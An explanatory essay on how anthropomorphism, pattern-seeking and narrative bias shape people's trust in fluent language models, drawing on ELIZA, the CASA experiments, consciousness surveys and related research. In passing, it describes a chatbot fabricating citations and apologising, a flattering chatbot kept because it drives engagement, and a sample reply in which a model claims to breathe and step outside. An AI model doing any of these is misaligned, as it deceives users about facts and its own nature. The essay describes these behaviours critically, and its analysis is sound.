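# Anthropomorphism, pattern-seeking and narrative bias: how fluent language models exploit them

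## What the three tendencies are and what it means to exploit them

Anthropomorphism is the human tendency to attribute minds to things that may have none. Pattern-seeking is the tendency to see connections in what may be chance, and narrative bias is the tendency to believe a claim more readily when it belongs to a good story. These tendencies matter for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they can produce conversation, connections and stories on request, whether or not they are true.

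Anthropomorphism means attributing human-like mental states, traits or intentions to something that is not human. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* gives the example of people saying "thank you" to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. That may only be politeness, but someone who holds back a question so as not to tire Alexa is attributing a feeling to it.

Pattern-seeking goes wrong when people see a stronger connection than the evidence supports, which is called illusory pattern perception or apophenia. For example, a football supporter wears the same scarf to three matches, the team wins all three, and the supporter starts to feel that the scarf had something to do with the wins.

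Narrative bias is the tendency to judge a claim more probable because it is part of a coherent story. Suppose a bakery has shut. "The owner quarrelled with the landlord, fell ill from the strain and gave up the lease" sounds less like a guess than "The owner fell ill." But the longer explanation cannot be more probable, because it includes the illness and adds further claims.

### What makes a tendency a bias

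These tendencies are not mistakes in themselves, since many things that talk do have minds, many connections are real, and true accounts are usually coherent. A tendency becomes a bias when it makes people's judgements depart systematically from what the evidence supports.

Both halves of that definition need care. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, and counts truth among the norms. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, a critical review of his book, disputes that last step. People long ago believed that the sun went round the earth because their evidence pointed that way; they were wrong, and it seems odd to call them biased. On the reviewer's view the relevant norm is fitting belief to evidence. (The reviewer also doubts that every systematic error is a bias: someone who always makes the same slip in long division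 is just bad at long division.)

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, compare a person's beliefs with those of an ideal Bayesian, someone who starts from a probability and revises it exactly as far as each new piece of evidence warrants. Beliefs are systematically wrong, or biased, if they repeatedly miss this standard in the same direction, and merely noisy if they miss it at random. A single error therefore proves little about bias. A person can also be fooled without being biased, as when a woman takes a machine-written letter for a person's because every such letter she has ever received came from a person.

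### How developers build a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, and runs a vast quantity of writing through it. At each position, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The network comes to reproduce grammar, courtesy and the layout of an essay without anyone writing rules for them, because these regularities help to predict text. It reproduces many facts for the same reason, but it is trained to predict likely continuations, which can be false.

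A program at this stage may continue a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers train it further to respond as an assistant, using example conversations and preference training. In preference training, people usually compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer fits a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the language model towards answers it scores highly. Developers also train on mathematics and programming tasks where software can check the result without relying on human preferences.

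Text prediction trains a model to produce plausible text, and preference training trains it to produce text that people approve of. Both goals overlap with truth, since much writing is accurate and raters tend to prefer correct answers when they can recognise them. Problems can arise when raters can't tell which answers are correct.

### Why over-detection can pay

*Error Management Theory* (Haselton and Buss, 2000) offers a possible explanation for why the habit of seeing minds and patterns that are not there has survived, even though it looks harmful. A fire alarm can sound when there is no fire (a false alarm) or stay silent when there is one (a miss). With the same quality of information, making one error rarer makes the other more common. Because a miss is much worse, engineers set the alarm to go off too readily, which causes more errors in total but less damage. Haselton and Buss argued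 that natural selection would have biased human judgement in the same way wherever one kind of error was regularly more harmful than the other.

The size of the tilt is easy to work out. Let a miss cost 100 and a false alarm 1, let correct decisions cost nothing, and call the probability that the danger is real p. Ignoring the danger costs 100 × p on average. Acting costs 1 × (1 − p). Acting is the cheaper choice whenever

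100p > 1 − p, that is, p > 1/101.

That is just under one per cent. At the threshold, a person who follows the rule reacts to a hundred false alarms for every real danger, and is still acting sensibly. The general threshold is 1/(1 + z), where z is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. As McKay and Efferson point out, most of the drop in the threshold happens while z is still small. It is 1/2 when the two errors are equally bad, and already 1/5 when a miss is four times as bad.

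Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gets a threshold of 1/100 from nearly the same figures. In his example, an animal uses 100 calories to flee from a noise and would lose 10,000 if it stayed and the noise was a lion. It uses the 100 calories even when the lion is there and fleeing is correct, so the threshold is 100/10,000.

*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) uses the same reasoning to set a threshold for evidence. The threshold applies to the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the paper's example, there are nine sticks for every snake, and mistaking a snake for a stick is up to fifty times as harmful as jumping away from a stick. At fifty times, the threshold for jumping is about 0.18 (nine divided by fifty). Jumping is therefore the better choice even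 when an object's appearance is over five times as likely for a stick as for a snake.

The argument carries over to anthropomorphism fairly directly. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example of a rustle in the grass, where wrongly assuming a lion does little harm but wrongly assuming the wind may be fatal. For pattern-seeking, *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) cites a mathematical model by the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko, in which selection favours animals that often link the wrong cause to an effect, provided the occasional correct link brings a large enough benefit. Narrative bias fits less well, because preferring the fuller story of the bakery does not obviously help anyone avoid missing something important.

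This arithmetic shows less about evolution than it seems to, because the threshold governs action, and a person can act on a belief she holds very weakly. McKay and Efferson give the example of the actor George Clooney in a bar. Suppose a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap that he will approach a woman if he has a one per cent chance of success, and suppose he knows that two per cent of women are receptive. He approaches every woman and gets slapped 98 per cent of the time, even though his beliefs are accurate. Ordinary expected-utility theory, in which an agent weighs outcomes by their probability and value, already predicts this lopsided behaviour. Haselton and Nettle blur the distinction between action and belief when they define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if" it were true.

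The theory can explain biased beliefs, rather than just lopsided action, only if something prevented selection from producing accurate beliefs combined with cautious action. Johnson and colleagues suggest several possible obstacles. Brains cannot track all the relevant probabilities and consequences. A built-in bias may use fewer resources or work faster than calculation, and it may also have been the easiest change to make to existing machinery. These explanations are plausible, but none is based on measurements of ancestral brains.

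The evidence is mixed too. The theory's original example was men's tendency to overestimate women's sexual interest, and Haselton and Buss used the same logic to predict that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit. In a first study of 217 undergraduates, women did rate men as more inclined to avoid commitment than men rated other men (4.52 against 3.96 on a seven-point scale). But this compared women's opinions with men's opinions of other men, because men's actual intentions can't be measured directly. The overestimation itself has rival explanations. Men may be projecting their own interest, a possibility discussed in *The Role of Emotion Projection, Sexual Desire, and Self-Rated Attractiveness* (Samara, Roth and Kret, 2021). The review *Overperceiving desire, underestimating age* adds lapses of attention and the influence of the media. Jefferson argues that some of the evidence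 on unrealistic optimism, another bias the theory is supposed to cover, goes against the theory. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues find in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* that recent functional explanations of overconfidence and optimism leave important gaps.

*When is a causal illusion an illusion?* describes better-controlled experiments on causal judgement, in which participants reported a causal relation more often when correctly reporting one earned more points than correctly reporting its absence. So people do shift their threshold for reporting a cause with the stakes, but a shift within a single experiment isn't evidence of an inherited bias.

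Error management theory is best taken as an account of how over-detection could be useful, leaving open how it actually arose. It also gives no reason to think that over-detection helps now. *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* makes the same argument about harmless branches and snakes, and adds that in other settings the advantage can shrink or reverse. If the harms of the two errors in the worked example are swapped, the threshold rises from 1/101 to 100/101. A patient wondering whether to stop an essential medicine because a chatbot has linked it to her mild headaches is much closer to the swapped case.

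### Fluent text as evidence of an author

Fluency here means that a text is grammatical, relevant and well organised. It differs from processing fluency, which is how easy a reader finds something to take in.

For most of history, fluent text was excellent evidence that somebody had thought about something. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace the idea to Descartes, who held that a machine might utter particular words on cue but could never arrange them to suit the endless variety of situations people can respond to. In Alan Turing's later imitation game, an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person through text conversation. The link between language and thought was never perfect. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a simple conversation program from 1966, showed in his words "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion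 of understanding", as Reinecke and colleagues recall. But no machine could yet produce pages of new, relevant prose on almost any subject.

A likelihood ratio can illustrate the change, here with invented numbers. Suppose a reader receives a clear page that answers her particular question, and she wants to know whether a person thought it out and composed it. Suppose also that half of the pages people write in reply to such questions are this good. Before text generators, the alternatives were form letters and garbled automatic output, of which perhaps one page in 2,000 was this good. The ratio is then 0.5 divided by 0.0005, or 1,000, so a reader who started at even odds would have been justified in being 99.9 per cent sure of a human author.

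If language models write much of the text that no person composed, so that one page in four of it is equally polished, the ratio falls to 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, and the same even starting odds give a probability of two thirds that a person wrote a polished page. The starting odds may also have changed. If people write only one page in five, the probability is one third. If nearly everything the models produce is polished while people still write unevenly, the ratio drops below 1, and polish becomes evidence against a human author.

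A reader who has heard none of this and still applies the old ratio is out of date. She is biased if she has the new information but does not adjust her judgement as far as she should. Freire and colleagues think this bias is common, and that people may respond to a program as if it had a mind even when they know it is a program. They call this linguistic pareidolia, after the visual kind in which people see faces in clouds. They add that some psychological descriptions of a model may still be correct. Because the ratio is now weaker, fluency is no longer enough to settle the question, and other evidence is needed.

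### Three senses of "exploit"

A language model exploits a bias when the bias leads people to approve of the model, believe it or use it. This can happen whether or not anyone planned it, and the two cases require different evidence.

Sometimes the exploitation is a side effect of training. People write "I'm glad you asked", so a program trained to continue human writing will produce the phrase even if nobody rewarded it for doing so, and some readers will infer gladness. To show a side effect, researchers have to vary a feature such as warm wording, hold the content fixed and measure whether readers' beliefs or their use of the model change. They also have to check accuracy, because if the warmer answers in some setting are more often right, trusting them more may be good judgement.

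A stronger claim is that training selected the feature, meaning that it is present, or more frequent, because it won approval. Such selection needs no foresight. Johnson and colleagues describe a model of animal communication by the biologist R. Haven Wiley in which receivers that respond reluctantly can drive the evolution of exaggerated signals. To show selection in a language model, we need evidence that raters, or the model that stands in for them, prefer the feature when accuracy is equal, and that the feature becomes more common during preference training. Without the second finding, the feature might simply come from the text the model first learned from. The evidence would be stronger still if the feature became less common when the model was retrained without that preference.

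Calling exploitation deliberate is a claim about what developers intended. Freire and colleagues use "anthropomimesis" for the deliberate addition of human-like cues, such as a name, a voice or emotional language. These cues are easy to find in a product, but their presence does not show why the developer added them, since a conversational manner also makes software easier to use. Evidence of deliberate exploitation would be a specification, an instruction to raters or an internal message showing that the developer expected the cue to make people trust or use the product more than its accuracy justified.

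The line between selection and design is not always clear. A company may test two versions of a chatbot, find that people return more often to the flattering one and release it without asking why. This is selection by the company instead of by the training procedure. If an employee then explains why people return and the company keeps the flattering version for that reason, the product becomes a case of design.

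## Why people see a mind in something that talks

People attribute intentions to things much simpler than a chatbot, including things that use no language. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short animated film of two triangles and a circle moving in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. Freire and colleagues recount that the viewers saw a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. The shapes had no faces or voices, so the story had to come from their movement. Reinecke and colleagues cite a later experiment in which shapes on random paths gave an impression of chasing as long as they pointed the right way.

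The film shows how readily people use mental vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence about what they believe. A viewer could describe it by listing positions and speeds, but "the big triangle chased the little one into the house" is shorter and tells a listener more. A viewer can say this without thinking that a triangle can be afraid. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* that even observers who know the shapes are inanimate sometimes report them as animate. Research on computers and chatbots has the same difficulty, because it is much easier to observe how people describe or treat a machine than what they think it is.

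### The three-factor theory

People attribute moods to some objects more readily than others, and are more likely to accuse a printer of spite than a stapler. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that anthropomorphism depends on how readily knowledge of humans comes to mind and on two motives, the wish to predict how things will behave and the wish for company.

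The theory treats anthropomorphism as ordinary inference. According to the review *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a person who can't see inside something reasons from what she knows best, which is her experience of being human and of other people. Whatever brings that knowledge to mind makes anthropomorphism more likely. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* lists a human-like body, a voice, gestures and apparent membership of the user's own group as cues that do this in robots. A chatbot may have no body or voice, but it writes "I" and responds to what the user has just typed, which until recently almost only humans did. The theory therefore predicts that people will anthropomorphize a chatbot more than a search engine that returns the same facts as a list. It also predicts a weaker effect in an engineer who has spent the week debugging the code that picks each token,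 because she has other knowledge to reason from.

The wish to predict, which psychologists call effectance motivation, matters most when something behaves erratically and a person has a reason to care what it does next. Supposing that it wants something is one way to make sense of its behavior. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested this in five studies. People anthropomorphized a nonhuman agent more when it seemed less predictable or when they had a stronger incentive to understand it. Chicago Booth's *are you looking at me*, a report on Epley's research, says that considering objects activated the same parts of the brain as thinking about other people's mental states. Epley took this as a sign that talking about objects as if they had minds may be more than metaphor, though the overlap is weak evidence by itself because one brain region can serve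 several tasks.

Chatbots often trigger this motive because their answers vary. The program usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same question can get a careful answer on Monday and a thin one on Tuesday. According to the theory, a user with a deadline on Tuesday is especially likely to conclude that the chatbot is being lazy. This tendency should weaken as she learns what the chatbot does well and badly.

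The third factor is the wish for company. People who lack social contact, or want more of it, should be more inclined to attribute social qualities to something nonhuman. *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* applies this prediction to animated characters. By the same reasoning, a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening should see more warmth in its replies than an accountant who asks it about tax forms, even if the replies are identical. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) points out that people have reason to think about the minds of enemies, whose actions they try to anticipate, as well as those of friends, whose company they seek.

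*Social Cognition Unbound*, by the theory's proposers, says that the three factors appear to account for a significant amount of the variation in anthropomorphism. The factors are hard to separate with chatbots, because one product can write like a person, behave unpredictably and be available at any hour. Correlations do not help much. If lonely users attribute more feeling to a chatbot, loneliness may be the cause, or people who already regard the chatbot as a companion may be spending less time with their friends. Experiments that change one factor at a time, as Waytz and colleagues did with unpredictability, provide better evidence.

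### Is there a hyperactive agency detector?

Another account, from the study of religion, tries to explain why the tendency exists at all. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie and the psychologist Justin Barrett wanted to know why people so often believe in unseen beings. Barrett proposed that humans have a "hyperactive agency detection device", a mental mechanism that infers an agent from slight evidence. He and Guthrie justified it with the same reasoning as error management theory. Freire and colleagues also describe Lisdorf's variant, in which people over-detect both purpose and agency when an event is ambiguous.

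This argument explains why such a mechanism would be useful. There is little direct evidence that people have one, and some of the experiments that seem to support it have a simpler explanation. Reinecke and colleagues describe a study by Andersen and colleagues in which participants walked through a virtual forest looking for other beings. The experimenters told some participants that the chance of meeting one was 5 per cent and told others it was 95 per cent. The forest was empty. Participants reported more beings in mist than in clear conditions, but the expectations they had been given had the largest effect.

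An ideal Bayesian who trusted the experimenters would show the same pattern. If a person and a tree are equally likely to produce a dim shape in the mist, seeing the shape should not change anyone's estimate. Someone who started out 95 per cent sure that a person was there would stay at 95 per cent, and someone who started at 5 per cent would stay at 5. To reach even odds, the participant who started at 95 per cent would need to see something nineteen times as likely to come from a tree as from a person. Her false alarms come from normal reasoning applied to a false instruction, and do not require a detector with a built-in bias towards seeing people.

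Reinecke and colleagues cite another experiment, in which people were told that images of pure noise might contain letters or faces and reported seeing them over a third of the time. If suggestion makes people see letters as well as faces, the result points to a general effect of expectation, since letters are not agents. To show that agency detection in particular is hyperactive, researchers would have to find that people mistakenly detect agents more often than other things when expectations and stakes are equal.

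Expectation may also be the more useful idea for chatbots, because a conversation can last for hours and leaves a transcript, unlike a brief, ambiguous rustle in the grass. Reinecke and colleagues suggest that prior belief contributed to the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. In one exchange, he told the model he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A question like this makes the model likely to agree, and its agreement then looks like confirmation.

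There is better evidence that conversation itself acts as a cue, even in infancy. In a study that Reinecke and colleagues describe, infants of 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which answered in varying beeps. When the box turned left or right, the infants looked the same way, as they do with people but not with inanimate objects. Across several such studies, infants relied more on conversation than on whether a thing looked like an agent or could move by itself. This suggests that people treat back-and-forth exchange as a sign of agency before they can talk, though it doesn't show that the infants believed the box had feelings.

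### What kind of mind people attribute

In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked people to compare the mental capacities of various characters, including a baby, a chimpanzee, a robot and God. They found that the capacities formed two groups, with ratings rising and falling together within each. Experience covers capacities to feel, such as hunger and pain, and agency covers capacities to plan and act, such as self-control and memory. A character can rank high on one and low on the other. For example, a user may think that a chatbot can plan a holiday but be sure that it cannot enjoy one.

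Weisman and colleagues argued in 2017 that people distinguish three dimensions, which they called body, heart and mind. Chen and colleagues summarise body as physiological sensations and self-initiated behaviour, heart as emotions and social or moral agency, and mind as perception and thought. But they also cite research by Colombatto and Fleming in which two dimensions, experience and intelligence, were enough for technological artefacts.

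The number of dimensions depends partly on which beings and capacities the researchers ask about, because the method groups answers by how they vary, regardless of what the words mean. This can group items oddly. When Chen and colleagues sorted their survey items by the statistical pattern in Weisman's data, "doing computations" landed in the heart category and "having intentions" in the body category. The three labels are therefore a rough guide for language models, which compute without having a body. The distinction between planning and feeling is more reliable, and Chen and colleagues' participants rated models much higher on mind items than on body items.

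The distinction also affects which mistakes a user is likely to make. Someone who overestimates a chatbot's agency may trust it to book flights when it can't do so reliably, while someone who overestimates its experience may feel guilty about closing the window.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the 1966 conversation program ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The program followed rules from a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who often reflects a patient's words back as questions. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because the role required almost no knowledge of the world. If a patient mentions a boat, a therapist can ask about it without knowing what a boat is.

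In one of Weizenbaum's examples, the user types "You are very helpful." ELIZA scans the sentence for keywords and applies a rule for the highest-ranking one. It swaps "you" for "I", which gives "I are very helpful", then adds the words after "I are" to the rule's stock phrase, "What makes you think I am". The reply is "What makes you think I am very helpful?" If the user had typed "You are a wooden spoon", the same rule would have produced "What makes you think I am a wooden spoon?"

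When the program found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on", or returned to a remark it had stored from earlier in the conversation. If a user mentioned her boyfriend at the start, the program might bring him up again several lines later, which in a human therapist would be a sign of attention.

Weizenbaum reported that people became emotionally involved with his program, ELIZA, very quickly. In the most famous story, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. He later wrote that short exposure to the program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people." The tendency to read more understanding into a program's output than its workings justify became known as the ELIZA effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the example of a customer who sees "THANK YOU" on a cash machine and thinks the machine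 is grateful.

The evidence about the program is much better than the evidence about its users. In 2024 engineers rebuilt ELIZA from its 1965 source code and reproduced the published conversations almost exactly. The stories about users include no count of how many people tried the program, no measure of what they believed and no comparison group. The secretary's request is also ambiguous. She may have thought ELIZA understood her, or she may just not have wanted her employer to read what she was typing. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam has said that her father took the episode as proof of the woman's foolishness and overlooked her need for an outlet for her feelings.

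Other observers saw something closer to play. The sociologist Sherry Turkle described users who tried to trick ELIZA into exposing itself, and many more who avoided questions that would make it talk nonsense. The latter presumably had some idea that the program had weak points. ELIZA is good evidence that a very simple program can sustain an engaging conversation when the user helps, but we can't infer much from it about how many people were deluded.

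### Social rules for computers

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University studied the question in the laboratory through a research programme called Computers Are Social Actors (CASA). They took a finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer and checked whether the finding still held. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) give an everyday example of the rule behind their best-known experiment. If Reeves or Nass telephoned to ask how you liked their book, you would probably say it was fine, but you might give a stranger a franker answer.

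In the experiment, published in 1994, a computer tutored thirty undergraduates. Heyselaar (2023) describes the procedure in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. The computer presented twenty facts about American culture, gave a twelve-question test, told every student that eight answers were right and praised its own teaching. Ten students rated the tutor on the same machine, ten on an identical machine in another room and ten on paper. The computer called itself "this computer", never "I", and used no language that suggested emotion.

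Students who rated a computer on that same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who rated it on a different computer gave it 4.5. The first group's ratings also varied less, which the experimenters took as a sign of white lies because they expected honest opinions to differ more than polite ones. Nass's group later reported that people reciprocated favours from computers and applied gender stereotypes to them. The students used computers daily, and participants in this line of research denied being polite to a machine.

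Nass and Moon (2000) argue in *Machines and Mindlessness* that people can be polite to a thing they know has no feelings because they apply social rules mindlessly. They have practised these rules so often that a few cues, such as words on a screen and a turn to reply, trigger them, and they do not stop to ask whether the rules make sense here. Reeves and Nass describe how the puppeteer Shari Lewis brought her puppet Lamb Chop to a congressional hearing. After the puppet had "spoken", a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with it. He presumably knew how puppets work, but he was following the rules of a hearing.

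Nass and his colleagues, including Reeves and Moon, therefore rejected anthropomorphism as the explanation for their results. Reeves and Nass defined it as a mistaken belief that inanimate objects are human, and by that definition it is rare. They disagree with other psychologists partly about what the word means, since most now count weaker attributions too. But it is still a factual question whether people who act politely toward a machine hold some belief about it, perhaps one they would deny if asked. Earlier attempts to answer that question gave mixed results, according to the University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies*.

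### The failure to replicate

Reeves and Nass attributed mindlessness to evolution. The human brain developed in a world where anything that acted socially was a person, so "all people automatically and unconsciously respond socially" to media, whatever their experience. If that is right, people should respond to media as socially now as they did thirty years ago.

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts but leaving out the paper condition. This time the two groups gave the same average rating, 5.7, and the spread of their answers did not differ reliably.

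Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s even experienced users mostly used computers to write documents and e-mails, so a computer that commented on their performance was strange, but by 2022 it no longer was. She notes that later studies found social responses to a voice navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, when these were new, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. This sorting is not very convincing, because it was done after the results were known, and it is hard to see why a chatbot was no longer new in 2003 if a robot was still new in 2016.

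The original effect may also have been a fluke, or much smaller than it looked. With ten people per group, a difference reaches conventional statistical significance only if it is at least about 0.94 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology, so significant results from studies this small tend to overestimate the true effect. The 1994 difference was about 1.5 standard deviations. Heyselaar's data rule out anything near that size, but by a rough calculation they are still consistent with a politeness effect of up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

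The replication also has weaknesses, some of which Heyselaar acknowledges. She could not obtain the original model of computer, and participants familiar with cloud storage may have assumed that the two machines shared data and so been polite to both. Her Dutch participants may also have cared less about facts on American teenagers than Stanford students did. Still, an experiment with 132 people is better evidence about this effect than one with 30, and the claim that everyone responds this way automatically, regardless of experience, looks wrong.

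The result does not carry over directly to chatbots. The desktop computer in the experiment was designed to offer almost no social cues, whereas a chatbot offers many. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that the original studies typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, while current chatbots can adapt to a user and keep information from earlier sessions. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a proposal that people who often use such systems also adapt, developing separate habits for them in place of those they learned with humans. A regular user who types "please" may be following a custom for chatbots, much as people say "over" on a two-way radio.

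### Linguistic pareidolia

Language models have revived a question left unresolved in the era of desktop computers, because their text resembles a thinking person's far more closely than ELIZA's did. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in such text, but only when the language is not sufficient evidence for the capacities people attribute to the model. Coherence, self-reference, emotional wording and apparent responsiveness can all trigger it. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) suggests that people use fluent, responsive language as a rule of thumb for the presence of a mind, and points out that similar output does not show that a similar process produced it.

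Freire and colleagues think grammar may strengthen anthropomorphism without causing it. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", for example, the program is the subject of "says", where English usually puts a speaker.

The comparison with faces in clouds is only partly helpful, because a model's text doesn't resemble human thought by accident. The model learned from human writing, and this can produce more than a surface resemblance. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues with a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered this representation, its moves changed. Someone who said that this model "keeps track of the board" would be describing something real.

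Calling a user's impression linguistic pareidolia labels it an error but does not show that it is one. We would also need a separate reason to think that the text is poor evidence for the capacity the user attributes to the model. The term was proposed in a review of existing work, which included no experiment of its own to show that reading text and seeing faces in objects involve a common mechanism.

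### The intentional stance

The main reply to this suspicion comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that people can predict some systems best by treating them as if they had beliefs and goals. He called this strategy the intentional stance. Someone using it works out what the system ought to believe, given its information, and what it is trying to achieve, then predicts that it will do whatever serves that goal. In Dennett's example, a player who attacks a chess program's queen could in principle predict the reply by tracing every step of the computation, but she would never finish. If she instead assumes that the program "wants" to protect its queen and "believes" that a bishop is under threat, she can predict a good deal in seconds.

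The same method works for a language model. Suppose a programmer pastes outdated instructions into a conversation, and the model keeps writing a command in its old form. "It thinks we're on the old version" is a useful description because it predicts that the model will make related mistakes elsewhere and will probably stop when she pastes in the current instructions. If both happen, she has good grounds for talking this way. If the model keeps using the old command after that, the description has failed and she should look for another explanation, such as how often the old form appeared in the training data.

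Each mental ability that people attribute to a model needs its own evidence. A person who can explain a rule of grammar can usually follow it, so a user may expect the same of a model that has just explained the rule well. If the model then breaks the rule in its next sentence, the user was wrong to assume that abilities that go together in people also go together in models.

Philosophers disagree about how much a successful prediction proves, though a programmer who only wants to fix her code doesn't need to settle this. Freire and colleagues present the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about the system's real nature. Dennett went further and held that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. His critics think beliefs require something more, such as the right kind of inner process or contact with the world. The same disagreement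 arises over whether models intend to communicate. Carlos Montemayor argued that the early model GPT-3 did not, because it had no communicative goals. Attah replied that models may have communicative intentions in a weak sense, because they select among possible outputs.

Predictive success supports claims about feelings or sincerity much less well. An apology is sincere when the speaker regrets what she did, and regret normally shows in her later behaviour. Suppose a chatbot cites an article that does not exist, apologises warmly when the user complains, and then cites another nonexistent article. "It is sorry" would have predicted more care the second time. A simpler description, that apologies commonly follow complaints in the text the model learned from, predicts the apology without implying anything about the next citation. Freire and colleagues mention a suggestion by Murray Shanahan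 and colleagues to treat the dialogue as role-play, which fits such cases. One can then say that the character is apologetic, as one says that Hamlet is angry, without attributing the emotion to whatever produces the lines.

Even if a chatbot took more care after apologising, this would not settle whether it felt regret, because its behaviour could improve with or without the feeling. What it writes about its feelings does not settle this either, since it learned from people who were describing theirs. Researchers who take the possibility of machine consciousness seriously, such as Butlin and colleagues, instead compare how a system is organised with the requirements for consciousness in scientific theories. Butlin and colleagues concluded that current systems do not appear to be conscious but that future ones might meet some of the conditions. In a survey that Freire and colleagues cite,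 AI researchers gave a median probability of 1 per cent that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 25 per cent that they would exist by 2034.

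## How human-like cues in model text change trust

Most experts doubt that current chatbots are conscious. The public is more open to the idea, but surveys can easily overestimate how far people accept it.

### How many people see a mind

In July 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents whether ChatGPT could be conscious. Two-thirds thought it had some degree of consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works. She concluded that for most of the general public "AI consciousness is already a reality".

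This overstates the result. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (ChatGPT clearly has no conscious experiences) to 100 (it clearly does), and the two-thirds includes everyone who chose a number above 1. Someone who answers 4 may well mean that ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to 410 Americans in the summer of 2024. In that sample, 57 per cent chose a number above 1, but the median answer was only 6. The average was 21.5 because a minority gave much higher ratings.

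People are far more willing to credit a model with thinking than with feeling. The same 410 participants rated ChatGPT on twenty capacities. Their ratings averaged 59 out of 100 for capacities connected with intelligence, such as memory and planning, but only 12 for those connected with experience, such as fear and happiness. *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), a conference poster, reports how 529 people rated ChatGPT against other beings. They rated its capacity to think above that of infants, animals and robots, but not above that of adults, and its capacity to feel below that of every other being except robots.

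How people judge an AI also depends on the word used in the question. Longin and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 1,100 people short scenarios about an agent that responded more or less strongly to events around it, such as a sound or someone else's emotions. Some participants read about an AI and others read the same scenario about a human. As SciTechDaily reports, stronger responses raised ratings of consciousness for both, but participants rated even the most responsive AI as less conscious than the least responsive human. The gap between AI and human was much smaller when the question was about awareness.

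A likely reason is that "aware" can mean simply that something detects and reacts to its surroundings. A driver can say her car is aware of the lane markings without thinking it experiences anything. A closely related preprint, *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems*, suggests that people choose a meaning partly based on the other questions they are asked. When its UK participants rated awareness alongside consciousness, they judged highly responsive machines less aware than equally responsive humans. The other questions in a survey can therefore raise or lower its figure for "awareness".

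It is less clear whether using chatbots makes people see more mind in them. In the 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT more also attributed more consciousness to it. In the 2024 sample, there was no such link for ordinary chatbots, and consciousness ratings rose only with use of social companion apps such as Replika. Talking regularly with a companion app may persuade people that it has a mind, or people who already see minds in machines may be more likely to want one as a companion.

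Technical knowledge does not guarantee scepticism. *Personality testing of large language models* reports that Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient, claimed it matched a human child in perception and in its ability to express thoughts and feelings. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, he was impressed by its apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google and the scientific community rejected his claim. His view was also unusual, since most people in these surveys gave ChatGPT very low ratings for feeling.

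### What models write that seems human

People can treat a chatbot like a human even when they know it isn't one. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledged had none. This fits Nass and Moon's account of mindless social behaviour towards desktop computers, so a label saying "you are talking to an AI" may leave much of the reaction in place.

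*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 behaviours that might encourage such reactions and measures how often models produce them. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, sorted the behaviours into four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and attempts to build a relationship with the user. One sample reply contains all four. A user describes feeling anxious at parties and asks how the model deals with uncomfortable situations. The model says that it understands how the user feels, that deep breaths have helped it, and that it sometimes steps outside for a few minutes.

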